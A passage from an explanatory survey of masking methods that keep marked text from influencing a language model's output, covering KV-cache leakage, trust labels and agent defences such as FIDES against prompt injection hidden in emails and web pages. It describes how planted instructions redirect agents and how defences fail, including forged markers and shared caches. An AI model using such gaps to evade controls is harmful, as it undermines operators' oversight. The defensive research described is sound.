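As in attention, $k_t$ and $v_t$ are the token's key and value, and $\phi$ is a function that transforms the key. The gate $f_t$, a number between 0 and 1 computed from the same token, controls how much of the old state is kept. Later tokens read only $R$. By the time D reads $R$, the contributions of B and C have been added together, so there is no separate connection from D to B that a mask could cut.

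Russinovich's solution evaluates the layer in two passes. The second pass computes the state as if the span's inputs were absent, and tokens outside the span use this version. In the formula above, this means carrying the old state past the span unchanged. Dropping only the term with the key and value would not be enough, because the gate $f_t$ also depends on the hidden token. The gate fades everything stored earlier, and the amount of fading could reveal something about the hidden word to later tokens.

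All five models with recurrent layers passed the four tests with this method. A test on one of them, Qwen3.5-4B, shows why the method is needed. Russinovich trained a version of the model to ignore marked text, without enforcing the veto, and then hid a fact in the marked span. This version gave the span only 0.29 times as much attention as the text just before it, compared with 2.75 times in the original model, but it still retrieved the fact 46% of the time. Russinovich concludes that the fact arrived through the recurrent state.

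*Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow* (2025) adapted attention knockout to Mamba models, which use recurrent layers in place of ordinary attention. As in transformers, cutting the flow of information from the subject's tokens to the final token in the later middle layers made the right answer much less likely.

### What remains visible

The veto hides a span's content but not its existence. With the veto on, a probe could still locate the span with close to 100% accuracy at every layer after the initial token vectors. The markers lie outside the masked region, so the model can read them, and the position numbers jump between them.

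If the bank marks a sentence only in files where an applicant has stated a religion, the presence of a marked span reveals that this applicant stated one. Including a marked field of the same length in the same place in every file, whether or not it is filled in, would remove that clue.

The markers must also be impossible to forge. If an outsider's text contains the closing marker, the span ends early and the model can read whatever follows. Russinovich recommends escaping such strings or choosing new random markers each time.

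A model's answers under the veto can also appear to contain information from text it had no access to. When Russinovich asked Gemma 3 4B whether documents mentioned something that appeared only in the span, it answered yes 34.8% of the time with the veto on. But the ordinary model answered yes to the same questions equally often about clean documents, so this was a general tendency to agree. Without that comparison, a tester could easily have mistaken it for a leak. The veto is therefore also useful for measuring other methods, because it shows how much apparent leakage remains when the true amount is zero.

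### Lowering the scores instead

A gentler approach is to subtract a finite number from the marked tokens' attention scores. Subtracting 12 multiplies a token's unnormalised weight by $e^{-12}$, or about 0.000006, but the token can still receive substantial attention if its original score was much higher than the others. If the marked token's score is 14 and the only other token's is 2, subtracting 12 makes them equal, and each gets half of the attention. The words in the marked span help determine its keys, so whoever writes them has some influence over these scores.

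Lin, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Computation Pruning for the Forgetting Transformer*, use a bound that shows how much one would have to subtract. Suppose that every score lies between $-U$ and $U$ and that a negative number $D$ is added to the scores of the tokens to be suppressed. A reading token can always attend to itself, where its score is at least $-U$ and has nothing subtracted. The weight of any suppressed token is therefore at most

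$$\frac{e^{U+D}}{e^{-U}} = e^{2U+D}.$$

With $U = 10$ and $D = -12$, the bound is $e^{8}$, or nearly 3,000. Attention weights never exceed 1, so in this case subtracting 12 guarantees nothing. To keep the combined weight of all suppressed tokens below some small number $\varepsilon$ in a context of $L$ tokens, it is enough that

$$D < -2U - \log L + \log \varepsilon.$$

For 4,096 tokens and a combined weight of at most 0.0045%, this means subtracting a little over 38. The weight is still positive, so in exact arithmetic the output still depends on the content. In 32-bit arithmetic, however, $e^x$ rounds to exactly zero once $x$ falls below about −104, so a large enough finite penalty can work as a hard mask if the scores have a known limit.

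*Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) applies a mask of any strength from 0 to 1 in every head and layer to estimate how much each token in a context contributes to the output. Intermediate strengths are useful for this estimate, but only a full-strength mask removes a token from both the numerator and the denominator of the softmax.

### Steering attention for emphasis

Partial masks work well for emphasis. *Tell Your Model Where to Attend* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2023) introduced PASTA, which lets a user highlight part of a prompt. In selected heads, PASTA multiplies the attention weights of all other text by 0.01, then rescales all the weights to sum to one. This is equivalent to subtracting about 4.6 from the other text's scores before the softmax. If that text originally had 90% of a head's attention, it ends up with about 8%.

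On four tasks, including following formatting instructions and using a new fact in place of an old one, PASTA raised LLaMA-7B's average score to 95, compared with 73 when the prompt included worked examples. It worked better when it changed only 50 to 100 of the model's heads than when it changed all of them. A method for excluding text must change every head, because any head that can still attend to the span can pass its content on. The same applies to SEKA, a more recent method from *Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting* (2026), which is also designed to concentrate attention on chosen text.

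### Gates that the model learns

Several newer architectures have gates that learn to reduce attention. These gates are meant to improve the model's predictions or save computation, and none is guaranteed to exclude a passage that an operator has marked.

In the Forgetting Transformer, each token produces a gate value between 0 and 1. When a token attends to an earlier one, the model multiplies the earlier token's unnormalised attention weight by all the gate values after it, up to and including the attending token's own. A hundred gates of 0.9 reduce the weight by a factor of nearly 40,000. Multiplying by the gates is the same as adding a finite negative number to the attention score, so it is a soft mask with the weaknesses described above.

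The Forgetting Transformer also cannot single out a passage. The gates between a span and a later token also apply to everything before the span, so a head that reduces the span's weight must reduce the weight of all earlier text at least as strongly. The model learns its gates by predicting text, so training favors keeping whatever is useful for prediction. In tests that hide a fact in a long document, the Forgetting Transformer found it almost every time within the context length used in training.

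Lin, Obando-Ceron and their co-authors went further and skipped the parts of attention that the gates had made negligible. This cut attention computation by about 70% without hurting performance. The skipped tokens get a weight of zero, but the model's own gates determine which tokens are skipped, and those tokens already had almost no influence.

*Selective Attention Improves Transformer* (2024) describes a model in which tokens can subtract a learned amount from the attention scores, reducing how much later tokens attend to earlier ones. *Elastic Threshold Attention* (2026) weakens scores that fall below a learned threshold, but during training it keeps every token in the softmax.

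Gates of this kind can even make exclusion harder. In both the Forgetting Transformer and Selective Attention, the tokens between two positions help determine how strongly the later position attends to the earlier one. A marked token could therefore change the attention between two tokens outside the marked span, even if neither attends to it. A span veto for such a model would also have to block this influence.

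The gate studied by Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, acts at a later point. It multiplies a head's output by values between 0 and 1 after the head has combined what it read:

$$Y' = Y \odot \sigma(X W_\theta)$$

$Y$ is the head's output, $X$ is the layer's input at the same position, $W_\theta$ is a learned matrix, $\sigma$ maps each number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies entries one by one. The marked and permitted text are already mixed in $Y$ when the gate is applied, so scaling the head's output to a tenth reduces both by the same factor. Qiu and colleagues wanted the gate to improve prediction and make training more stable, and it did both.

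The gate also reduced the average share of attention that their model gave to the first token of the text, from 46.7% to 4.8%. In many transformers, the first token seems to absorb attention that isn't needed elsewhere. Geva and colleagues found that blocking attention to this token hurt predictions substantially, whatever the token was. An operator who uses a hard mask should therefore avoid starting a masked span at the first token, since this could worsen the model's predictions for reasons unrelated to the span's content.

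### Training a model to imitate the veto

Someone who cannot change the software that runs a model could try training the model to ignore marked text. Russinovich trained six models to do this. Judged by their answers, the best versions were hard to tell from models under the real veto. They never retrieved a fact hidden in a span in tests where the original models always did, and a judge model found no measurable difference in how often their answers used the hidden content.

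The marked text still affected the models' internal computation. One version, which had learned only to match the veto's outputs, attended to the marked text about as much as the original model did, and a probe recovered the content every time. The best versions resisted such probes, but their logits still changed when random tokens replaced the marked text, by the amounts shown in the table. Each figure is the median for 40 documents and sums the changes over the model's whole vocabulary, so the figures are comparable only within a row.

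| Model | Original | Trained to imitate the veto | Span veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 1,600,000 | 67,000 | 0 |
| Qwen3-Coder 80B | 190,000 | 14,000 | 0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 310,000 | 19,000 | 0 |

Training had made the models much less dependent on the hidden text without cutting the connection.

The kind of text the models trained on also affected what they learned. Russinovich tested an imitation version of Gemma 3 4B, trained on news articles, on 18 files of program code. Each file had a security flaw inside a marked span. The original model flagged a vulnerability in 89% of the files and the imitation in 72%. The model under the veto still flagged 33%, because a reviewer can notice that something is missing or guess at the flaw from the surrounding code. When asked to repeat the files, the imitation reproduced the marked code 61% of the time, while the model under the veto never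 did.

Adding code to the training data largely solved this. An 80-billion-parameter model trained on both news and code came within one file of the veto on every measure. But an operator would have to anticipate every kind of document the model might process, whereas a mask does not depend on what the document is about. Russinovich advises against ever using a trained imitation to quarantine text.

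## What happens if the model has already read the content?

The span veto's guarantee holds because the veto is already in force when the model reads the first token after the marked span. But people often find out too late what they should have marked. A filter may flag a web page as hostile only after an assistant has read it. A bank employee may notice the sentence about religion only when the model has processed the whole loan file and is about to answer.

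Once the model has read the text, the KV cache holds keys and values for every sentence after the one about religion, all computed while that sentence was still readable. A mask applied at this point stops new tokens from attending to the sentence, but the later sentences' entries still contain whatever information the model drew from it. The answer's tokens can still attend to those entries, as D did to C's in the toy example.

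### Masking, deleting and recomputing

The text before the span poses no problem, because no token attends to later ones. For the text after it, the operator has three options:

1. Mask the span from now on, so that the question and the answer cannot attend to it.
2. Delete the span's entries from the cache.
3. Recompute the cache for everything after the span, with the span hidden or removed.

Masking the span's entries and deleting them have almost the same effect. A masked entry already gets an attention weight of zero, so deleting it has no further effect on attention, provided the remaining entries keep their position numbers. Deletion also frees memory, but neither option changes the entries after the span. In a model with recurrent layers, both options do even less, because they leave the running state unchanged. Only recomputing the later tokens replaces what they stored. Recomputing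 with the span hidden and every token in its original position gives the same result as applying a span veto from the start.

Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Positions Are Not Facts*, compared all three options on 600 short histories in which a later record replaces an earlier one. In one history, the creator of a comic-book character works for Dark Horse Comics, and an update then names a different creator, who works for Pixar. The researchers blocked the old record of who created the character and asked who employed the creator according to the earlier records. Both company names were still in the text, but the link from the character to Dark Horse was not. The table gives the share of these historical questions that each model answered correctly:

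| Model | Old record readable | Masked after reading | Cache entries deleted | Later text recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 88.2% | 74.0% | 74.0% | 32.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 85.8% | 80.2% | 81.3% | 60.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 97.0% | 82.3% | 82.2% | 44.8% |

The late mask reduced accuracy only about a quarter as much as recomputing did. In 520 of the 600 cases the right name still appears somewhere in the permitted text, and a model may also know the fact from training, so the accuracy that remains after recomputing does not come from a leak. The gap between masking and recomputing persisted on questions that the models got wrong without any history, which suggests that the extra accuracy under the late mask came from the context.

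The leftover information also made answers about the current state of affairs less accurate. Qwen3-32B answered 84.2% of these questions correctly with the old record masked and 95.7% after recomputing.

In another test, an early record contained a quantity with its unit, such as 12 hours, and a later record contained a new number and an instruction to use the earlier unit. When the researchers masked the early record after Qwen3-32B had read it, the model still gave the new number with the correct unit in 36 of 60 cases. When they instead deleted the record's text and recomputed the cache, it did so in 3 of the 60.

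Some systems depend on this effect. *MEMENTO* (Kontonis, Zeng et al., 2026) describes a model that reasons in blocks, summarises each block and then masks it. The model keeps the summary's cache entries, which it computed while it could still read the block. Recomputing those entries from the summaries alone lowered accuracy on AIME24, a set of competition mathematics problems, from 66.1% to 50.8%. Some of that drop may come from running the model in a way it was not trained for, but like the other results, this one suggests that a token's cache entry can hold much more than the token's own meaning. *Visual Memory Attacks Can Persist Through The KV-Cache* (Dobre, Schwinn et al., 2026) found that an image can also still influence a model after the image is removed from attention, although this does not happen by default.

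### What recomputing costs

Recomputing is exact but can be slow, because the cost depends on how much text follows the span and hardly at all on the span's own length. If $P$ tokens precede the span and $L$ tokens follow it, each attention head must make about

$$\sum_{i=1}^{L}(P+i) = LP + \frac{L(L+1)}{2}$$

comparisons. With 1,000 tokens before the span and 30,000 after it, that is 480 million comparisons per head, even if the span is a single sentence.

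In *KVEraser*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for a method that needed less computation. They had Qwen3-8B read long texts containing two sentences that gave different "magic numbers" for the same key, then tried to erase the first sentence. An erasure succeeded if the model gave only the second number when asked. They tried deleting the first sentence's cache entries, telling the model to ignore the sentence, and recomputing 15% of the text after it. Each either worked poorly even on the shortest texts or quickly got worse as the texts grew longer.

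Their own method replaces the erased sentence's entries and leaves the later ones unchanged. A small add-on to the model generates the replacements, and it is trained to make the model answer as if the sentence had never been there. In effect, the replacements counteract the traces in the later text. For a 100-token span in the example above, generating the replacements takes about 105,000 comparisons per head.

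On the magic numbers, this nearly matched full recomputation for texts of 1,000 to 32,000 tokens. As the texts grew from the shortest to the longest, its running time rose by 29.6%, while full recomputation's rose 17.6-fold. On question answering and tool selection, full recomputation was more accurate but 2.9 to 10.7 times slower.

Li and colleagues state that the later entries still reflect the erased text. The method therefore aims for the third standard, an unchanged answer, and does not provide noninterference. The same is true of the models that Russinovich trained to imitate the veto.

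### Making the answer pass through the chain of thought

Masking only the answer can still be useful for controlling the route information takes. Ordinarily, a model can write a chain of thought and then answer directly from the question. In *CASE*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) want the answer to depend on the question only through the written reasoning, so that the reasoning is a true account of how the model got there.

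CASE attacks this shortcut in training and again when the model runs. The training data start from questions with reasoning and answers written by a larger model, DeepSeek-V3.2, keeping only those with the right answer. Wang and colleagues then add three altered versions:

- the same question with reasoning that leads to a different answer, and that answer
- the original reasoning and answer, with a sentence added to the question saying that an MIT professor favours a wrong option
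- the original reasoning and answer with the question removed

The model learns to produce both the reasoning and the answer on the original data, but only the answer on the altered versions, so that it doesn't learn to write misleading reasoning. This teaches the model to make its answer follow the reasoning even when the question is missing or points to a different answer.

The model reads the question and writes its reasoning as usual. Once it starts on the answer, a hard mask at every layer and head stops the answer's tokens from attending to the question. In multiple-choice tasks, the options stay visible because the answer has to be one of them. In true-or-false tasks, the mask covers only 80% of the question's tokens so that the model can still identify what it is judging.

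The researchers tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and a seven-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek R1. They used 500 questions from each of four benchmarks: two sets of school science questions (ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge), a true-or-false test of common sense (StrategyQA) and a test of logical reading (LogiQA). Their faithfulness score combines four measurements:

- how often the answer changes when dots replace the reasoning ($F$)
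- how much it changes when the reasoning stops early ($E$)
- how often it changes when reasoning for another answer replaces the original ($I$)
- how often it changes when the question changes but the reasoning does not ($D$)

Only the last should be low, so the score is $\sqrt[4]{F \cdot E \cdot I \cdot (1-D)}$.

CASE had the highest score in all 12 pairings of model and benchmark. On average it was 37% above the best of the other methods in each pairing. Its accuracy averaged 74.88%, compared with 74.80% for whichever other method was most accurate in each pairing, so the gain in faithfulness cost nothing overall. The results for Llama on the science questions show where the gain came from:

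| Version of Llama-3.1-8B | ARC-Easy accuracy | ARC-Easy faithfulness | ARC-Challenge accuracy | ARC-Challenge faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 92.2% | 0.165 | 86.2% | 0.297 |
| Training only | 94.6% | 0.217 | 88.8% | 0.320 |
| Mask only | 93.4% | 0.627 | 84.4% | 0.630 |
| Training and mask (CASE) | 94.4% | 0.646 | 86.8% | 0.650 |
| Training, with the question deleted before the answer | 93.8% | 0.374 | 85.6% | 0.444 |

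Nearly all of the improvement in faithfulness comes from the mask, while the training mostly protects accuracy.

On StrategyQA, replacing the reasoning with dots changed Qwen3-8B's answer 99.8% of the time under CASE. A model that guessed between true and false would match its earlier answer about half the time, so most of those changes were probably failures to give a usable answer. The score is therefore weak evidence of how the model uses its reasoning.

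Wang and colleagues also prove a proposition about the mask, which is easy to mistake for a proof of faithfulness. Let $z$ be the question, $x$ the text of the reasoning and $y$ the answer. Their definition of faithful reasoning is

$$p(y \mid z, x) = p(y \mid x),$$

which means that anyone who knows the text of the reasoning learns nothing more about the answer from the question. What they prove is

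$$p(y \mid z, h_X) = p(y \mid h_X),$$

where $h_X$ stands for the cached states of the reasoning tokens. The model computed those states while it could read the question, so they may contain parts of the question that the text leaves out. Two different questions could lead to the same sentence of reasoning, word for word, with different cache entries behind it, and the answer may depend on the difference. The paper acknowledges this. It counts whatever the states retain as having passed through the reasoning, which is true of the computation but not of what a human reader sees.

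When the mask covered the whole question on StrategyQA, the trained Llama model still got 71.4% right, compared with 71.8% with no mask. This shows how much information about the question can get through in the reasoning's text and cache entries together, but the experiment cannot separate the two. Recomputing the cache entries with the question hidden, as Zhou and colleagues did with their histories, would separate them.

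The last row of the table comes closest to that test. With the question deleted, the model has to answer from the text of the reasoning, as the definition of faithfulness requires, yet the score is much lower. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the loss of the original states and conclude that masking is better. But on ARC-Easy the measurement for stopping the reasoning early was only 0.066, which means the model nearly always gave the same answer after reading only part of its reasoning. It is hard to see how a model could do that without the question. Changing the question, which the model supposedly could not read, altered 20% of its answers. Until someone explains these figures, the comparison is weak evidence that masking makes reasoning more faithful than deletion does.

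This kind of mask comes too late for the bank, because the model would write its whole assessment with access to the applicant's religion. To keep the religion out, the mask has to cover the reasoning too.

### A memory designed for deletion

Another solution is to build a model whose later cache entries never depend on earlier text. Wang and Liu (2026) do this in *Memory as a Cache* with an architecture called SMem. It splits the context into blocks of 64 tokens, and an encoder turns each block into memory entries without access to any other block. A second component, the reader, generates the text. Its tokens attend to one another only within the current block and look up any earlier content in the memory, which reading never changes.

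Deleting a block then only requires dropping its entries. No other entry depended on them, so the remaining memory is exactly what the model would have had if it had never encoded that block and the other blocks had kept their positions. The reader only has to redo its work on the current block. This result depends only on which parts of the model connect to which, so, like the span veto's guarantee, it holds regardless of what the model has learned. To remove a single sentence, an operator could re-encode its block without that sentence and replace the old version.

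Masking a standard transformer's cache in place leaves later entries unchanged, so Wang and Liu compared SMem with a transformer that recomputes everything after the deletion. SMem was 8.5 to 452 times faster at deleting a block and generating the next token. The 452-fold speedup comes from a context of about 262,000 tokens. The models had trained on contexts of 1,024 tokens, so that figure measures speed, not output quality.

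To test whether a model could still retrieve deleted content, they planted a key and a value in ordinary text and asked the model for the value. Across 40 combinations of model, context length and distance, accuracy before deletion ranged from 3% to 82%. After they deleted the block containing the value, accuracy was at most 0.3% in every combination. Deleting a neighbouring block instead changed accuracy by less than four percentage points.

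A model may still be able to produce content that has been exactly deleted from its memory. On a small copying task, removing every block that contained the evidence lowered accuracy from about 60% to 36%. The remaining accuracy came from the current block and the model's weights, which deletion doesn't affect.

How well SMem predicts text relative to a transformer depends on how the transformer encodes positions. Wang and Liu trained models of 160 million to 1.5 billion parameters and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. SMem ranged from 4.7% better to 2.8% worse than a transformer of the same size with the same position encoding. But a transformer with rotary position encoding, which most current models use, beat it by 7.4% to 8.5%. Adding rotary encoding to SMem closed between 29% and 59% of that gap. Developers also have to choose the design before training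 begins, so it can't help an operator who already has a standard model.

### Caches that several users share

Even a mask that covers every layer and head can fail if the cache comes from someone else's request. When many requests begin with the same long document, a server usually processes it once, stores the result and reuses it, which is called prefix caching.

Suppose a law firm's assistant holds a contract with one confidential clause. A partner who may read the clause asks a question first, and the server caches the whole contract with the clause readable. Then a colleague who may not read the clause asks about the same contract. The server applies the right mask for the colleague but reuses the cache because the contract's wording is identical. The colleague's question cannot attend to the clause, but it can attend to every later paragraph, and the model computed the cached entries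 for those paragraphs when the clause was readable.

Russinovich warns that a prefix cached while the span was readable voids the guarantee for every later request that uses it. A test of attention would miss this failure, because attention from new tokens to the clause is zero during the colleague's request. A substitution test on a freshly started server would also miss it, because the server would fill the cache under the mask. To catch the problem, a tester would have to send the partner's request first, then the colleague's, and repeat the pair with different words in the clause.

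A server should compute each cache under the same permissions as the requests that will use it, or keep a separate cache for each permission group. It must therefore look up caches by permissions as well as text. This reduces the savings from caching, since a document with ten independently restricted passages could require up to 1,024 versions of its cache. All users can still share the cache up to the first restricted passage, because nothing before that passage depends on what follows. If the document can be reordered, placing restricted passages near the end lets all users share most of the cache.

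## Can trust labels decide what the model may read?

A server that keeps a separate cache for each permission group needs a record of which group may read which text. Information-flow control, a long-established method in computer security, tracks this with trust labels, which are tags that record how secret a piece of data is or how trustworthy its source is. A fixed rule then labels everything a program computes from that data.

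Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give the rule for both kinds of label. For secrecy, a label can list the people who may read a document. Text that draws on two documents may go only to people who may read both. If A, B and C may read one document and B, C and D the other, the combined label is

$$\{A,B,C\} \sqcup \{B,C,D\} = \{B,C\},$$

where $\sqcup$ stands for combining two labels. For trustworthiness, the simplest scheme has the labels "trusted" and "untrusted", and anything that draws on both kinds of data is untrusted.

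In ordinary software, the code shows which inputs a result depends on. If a line sets $c$ to $a+1$, then $c$ needs the label of $a$ but not the label of another variable $b$. A language model's code doesn't show which parts of the context the model used for an answer, and attention gives every answer token access to all of it. The safe default is therefore to give the answer the most restrictive label among everything the model read.

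### One private document among three

Suppose a bank's assistant has three documents in its context: a published list of interest rates, a public brochure about mortgages, and a private loan file. An employee makes three requests in a row.

| Request | What the answer draws on | Label of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| What is our current mortgage rate? | The public list | Private |
| Turn that into a notice for the website. | The first answer | Private |
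| Translate the notice into Spanish. | The second answer | Private |

The bank's rule forbids publishing the notice, even though nothing in it comes from the loan file. Removing the loan file after the first request would not help, because the first answer already carries the private label and passes it on. Security researchers call this label creep. If one document in ten is private and an assistant retrieves 20 at random, about 88% of its contexts will contain at least one private document.

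For a single call, the default adds fewer unnecessary labels than this example suggests. *Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined calls to language models in programs from 2,103 families of open-source repositories. Only 12–14% of the inputs had no visible effect on the output, so most labels were warranted. The problem grows in long chains of calls, where one unnecessary label restricts every later step.

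If the system knows in advance where an answer will go, it can avoid label creep by retrieving only documents that the destination may receive, as Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024) point out in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*. For the website notice, the assistant would get the two public documents but not the loan file.

### Labels inside the attention mask

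Gupta (2025) builds trust labels into attention in *Can AI Keep a Secret?*. His method, Contextual Integrity Verification (CIV), ranks sources from the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) down through the user, tools and documents to web pages. It cryptographically signs each token so that an attacker cannot raise the token's rank, and uses the ranks to set a hard attention mask.

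In the reported tests, attacks on an unprotected Llama-3-8B succeeded 54% of the time on a set of 100 prompts and 48% of the time on a set of 246. With CIV, none succeeded. On ten kinds of harmless task, the protected model's output matched the original's token for token 93.1% of the time. The average response took about 9.2 seconds with CIV, compared with 4.4 without it.

However, the mask in the paper does not do what its theorem requires. Let $T_i$ be the trust level of the token doing the reading and $T_j$ that of the token it would read. The mask is

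$$M_{i,j} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } T_i \ge T_j \\ -\infty & \text{if } T_i < T_j. \end{cases}$$

In Gupta's example, the system prompt has trust 100, the user 80 and a web page 20. A web token cannot read the system prompt because the token's trust is lower, but a user token can read the web page because the token's trust is higher.

The theorem concerns the opposite direction. If token $p$ has lower trust than token $q$, then $p$ should have no effect on the final state of $q$:

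$$T_p < T_q \;\Rightarrow\; \frac{\partial H_q^{(N)}}{\partial e_p} = 0.$$

Here $e_p$ is the input vector of $p$ and $H_q^{(N)}$ is the state of $q$ after the last layer. For this to hold, the mask must stop the user's tokens from reading the web page, but it allows them to. A misprint is unlikely, because the same inequality appears in two formulas, and an optional part of the design also assumes that low-trust tokens cannot read high-trust ones. The mask does suit another of Gupta's goals, keeping secrets in the system prompt from leaking.

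Reversing the inequality would make the theorem hold but add little protection. The system prompt usually comes first, then the user's request, then the web page, and a transformer's causal mask already stops earlier tokens from attending to later ones. The reversed mask would add protection only for trusted text that follows untrusted text, such as the user's next message.

Reversing the mask would not protect the answer either. Under CIV, each generated token inherits the lowest trust level in the text before it, so once a web page is in the context, the answer's tokens have trust level 20. With the reversed mask, they could attend to everything, including instructions planted in the page. With the mask as printed, they could attend to the page but not to the system prompt or the user's question. Russinovich criticises CIV because the model still reads untrusted text during generation,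 which is true with either mask.

So neither version of the mask explains why planted instructions never worked in the tests. Gupta also reports replacing 20 of Llama-3-8B's 32 decoder layers. If the other 12 kept their ordinary attention, high-trust tokens could still attend to low-trust text in those layers. Until someone reconciles the formula, the code and the results, the 0% figure is weak evidence for this design.

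Trust labels can still control a mask that works. The system would use them to find the spans that the answer's recipient may not read, then apply a span veto to each. The proof given earlier applies to this veto.

### Checking labels before the agent acts

Costa and colleagues leave the model unchanged and enforce labels in the software around it. Their system, FIDES, is for agents, which are models that can call tools for tasks such as reading email or transferring money. Before each call, FIDES checks that nothing untrusted influenced a consequential action and that private data goes only to people who may read it.

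With these checks alone, one untrusted email in the context would block every later consequential action. FIDES therefore hides restricted data from the main model. For example, a user asks the agent to summarise three emails and send the summary to a colleague:

1. The main model calls the email tool. FIDES stores the emails in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name.
2. The main model asks a second, isolated model to summarise that variable. The isolated model has no tools, and its summary goes into another variable.
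3. The main model calls the messaging tool with the colleague's name and the name of the second variable, and FIDES inserts the summary.

The main model chose the tool and the recipient without reading the emails, so a planted instruction cannot redirect the message. The instruction can still corrupt the summary, for instance by making the isolated model return an empty one.

Some tasks require a decision based on the hidden text, such as whether an email asks for a meeting. The main model can then query the isolated model and receive a yes or no. Costa and colleagues argue that a policy may allow this because a single bit is unlikely to carry an attack.

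Even a yes-or-no answer can be discriminatory. Asked "Should the bank approve this loan?", the isolated model could base its answer on the applicant's religion. Restricting the form of an answer keeps instructions from getting through, but doesn't control which facts the answer depends on.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack environments. They combined these with 36 malicious goals, hidden as instructions in the data that the agent reads. An ordinary agent based on GPT-4o carried out the planted instructions 152 times. With label checks, no agent did so even once, whether or not it hid any data. Hiding data mattered for how much useful work the agents could still do. The table gives the share of user tasks completed when there was no attack:

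| Agent based on GPT-4o | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No label checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 84.3% |
| Label checks only | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 41.9% |
| FIDES | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 50.0% |

Some of FIDES's failures came from the model's poor handling of variables. With OpenAI's o1, a more capable model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%. Other failures were intended, because many of the banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy forbids when the file is untrusted.

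FIDES guarantees explicit secrecy, which is weaker than noninterference. It controls the data a tool call sends, but not what an observer can infer from the agent's choice of calls. If an agent sends a standard public notice only when a private file shows a missed payment, the notice contains nothing private, but its arrival reveals the missed payment. To prevent this, FIDES would have to forbid almost every publicly visible action once the agent has used private data. Costa and colleagues consider that too restrictive.

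### Hiding the untrusted parts of a web page

Web pages are harder to label than emails because an agent has to see the page to use it, and the site's own menus sit next to text written by strangers. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) uses the page's underlying structure to separate the two. Before the agent sees the page, the method replaces reviews, comments and anything else the site's owner cannot vouch for with placeholders such as "user comment". Although the method is called masking, it is a form of deletion, since the agent's model never receives the text.

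If the agent needs something from a hidden element, it asks an isolated model a question about that element. The reply must be a yes or no, a number, a date or a choice from a list.

Nikolić and colleagues tried this with Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on 100 tasks across ten websites they built. The agents did as well as without the method, even on tasks that needed the hidden text. The median cost per task rose by between 5% and 84%, although about 15% of the tasks became cheaper, apparently because the agent had less clutter to read. On GitLab, a real platform for software projects, the method made the agents fail some tasks that needed free text, such as naming the feature that an issue requests. Letting the isolated model return text that a user had approved restored the original success rate.

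None of the attacks succeeded in a strengthened version of WASP, a benchmark of prompt injections against web agents. These results look much better than those of FIDES, but they come from newer models and different tasks, so the comparison is weak evidence about which design is better.

An attacker can still make the isolated model return a wrong value of the right type, such as "critical" for an unimportant issue. An agent choosing which issue to work on may then pick the wrong one.

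The guarantee also depends on correct labels, because any untrusted content the labels miss would reach the agent in full. The researchers labelled three real sites by hand, and 15 to 30 rules per site covered all the untrusted regions. They also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write the rules from a copy of each page with its text removed, so that planted text could not influence the labelling. It missed none of the kinds of untrusted element on Reddit, about 7% on Booking.com and 11% on GitLab.

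### Dropping labels that made no difference

Siddiqui and colleagues tackle label creep by finding documents that the answer did not need. In the example with three documents, their method would work as follows:

1. The model answers the question about the mortgage rate with all three documents in its context.
2. The system measures how well the model predicts the same answer from the two public documents alone.
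3. If it predicts the answer almost as well, the system runs the model again with only the public documents.
4. The system discards the first answer and returns the new one with a public label.

Step 2 compares the answer's perplexity (PPL) in the two contexts. If $y$ is the first answer and $C$ the full context, the public documents are sufficient when

$$\mathrm{PPL}(y \mid C_{\text{public}}) - \mathrm{PPL}(y \mid C) \le \lambda,$$

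where $\lambda$ is a tolerance that the operator chooses.

This test can be wrong, and an attacker can try to mislead it, but the answer the system returns comes from a run without the private document. The guarantee therefore comes from deletion, and the test only chooses what to delete. A small leak remains because the private document can affect whether the system finds a public answer. Someone who sees only public answers could infer from a missing one that the private document mattered.

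In 20 of 40 short conversations with a tool-using assistant, the answer could have had a less restrictive label. The method found that label in 17 of the 20 with the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 and in 19 with the 70-billion-parameter version. On a harder set of questions about news articles, the smaller model found 57% of the possible improvements and the larger one 39%. In 23% of the cases where the smaller model relaxed the label, it dropped an article that the original answer needed. The new answers were still safe to release but may have been worse than the originals.

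The method needs extra runs of the model. It needs few when the only labels are public and private, but the number can grow exponentially if every document has its own label. An attacker can also add distracting text to prevent the system from finding a less restrictive label.

### Measuring the flow

Measuring how much a span influenced the output would make rerunning the model unnecessary. In *GIF*, Štorek, Holzer and colleagues (2026) propose such a measure, called Geometric Information Flow. If a little random noise $U$ were added to the input vectors of the span's tokens, the flow would be the mutual information $I(U;Y)$ between the noise and the next token $Y$, or how much seeing that token would reveal about the noise. The flow is zero if the token doesn't depend on the noise.

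Computing this exactly is infeasible for a large model, so Štorek and colleagues use an approximation:

$$\mathrm{GIF}(\tau) = \tfrac{1}{2}\log\det(I + \tau M)$$

Here $\tau$ is the variance of the noise, $I$ is the identity matrix, and $M$ is a matrix that describes how strongly small changes to the span's vectors move the probabilities of the next token. They proved, with a computer-checked proof, that

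$$I(U;Y) \le \mathrm{GIF}(\tau) + o(\tau) \quad \text{as } \tau \to 0.$$

The term $o(\tau)$ is an error that shrinks faster than $\tau$. "Locally sound" here means that, for one particular prompt and sufficiently small noise, the score underestimates the flow by no more than this error. The theorem does not give the size of the error at the noise level an operator actually uses.

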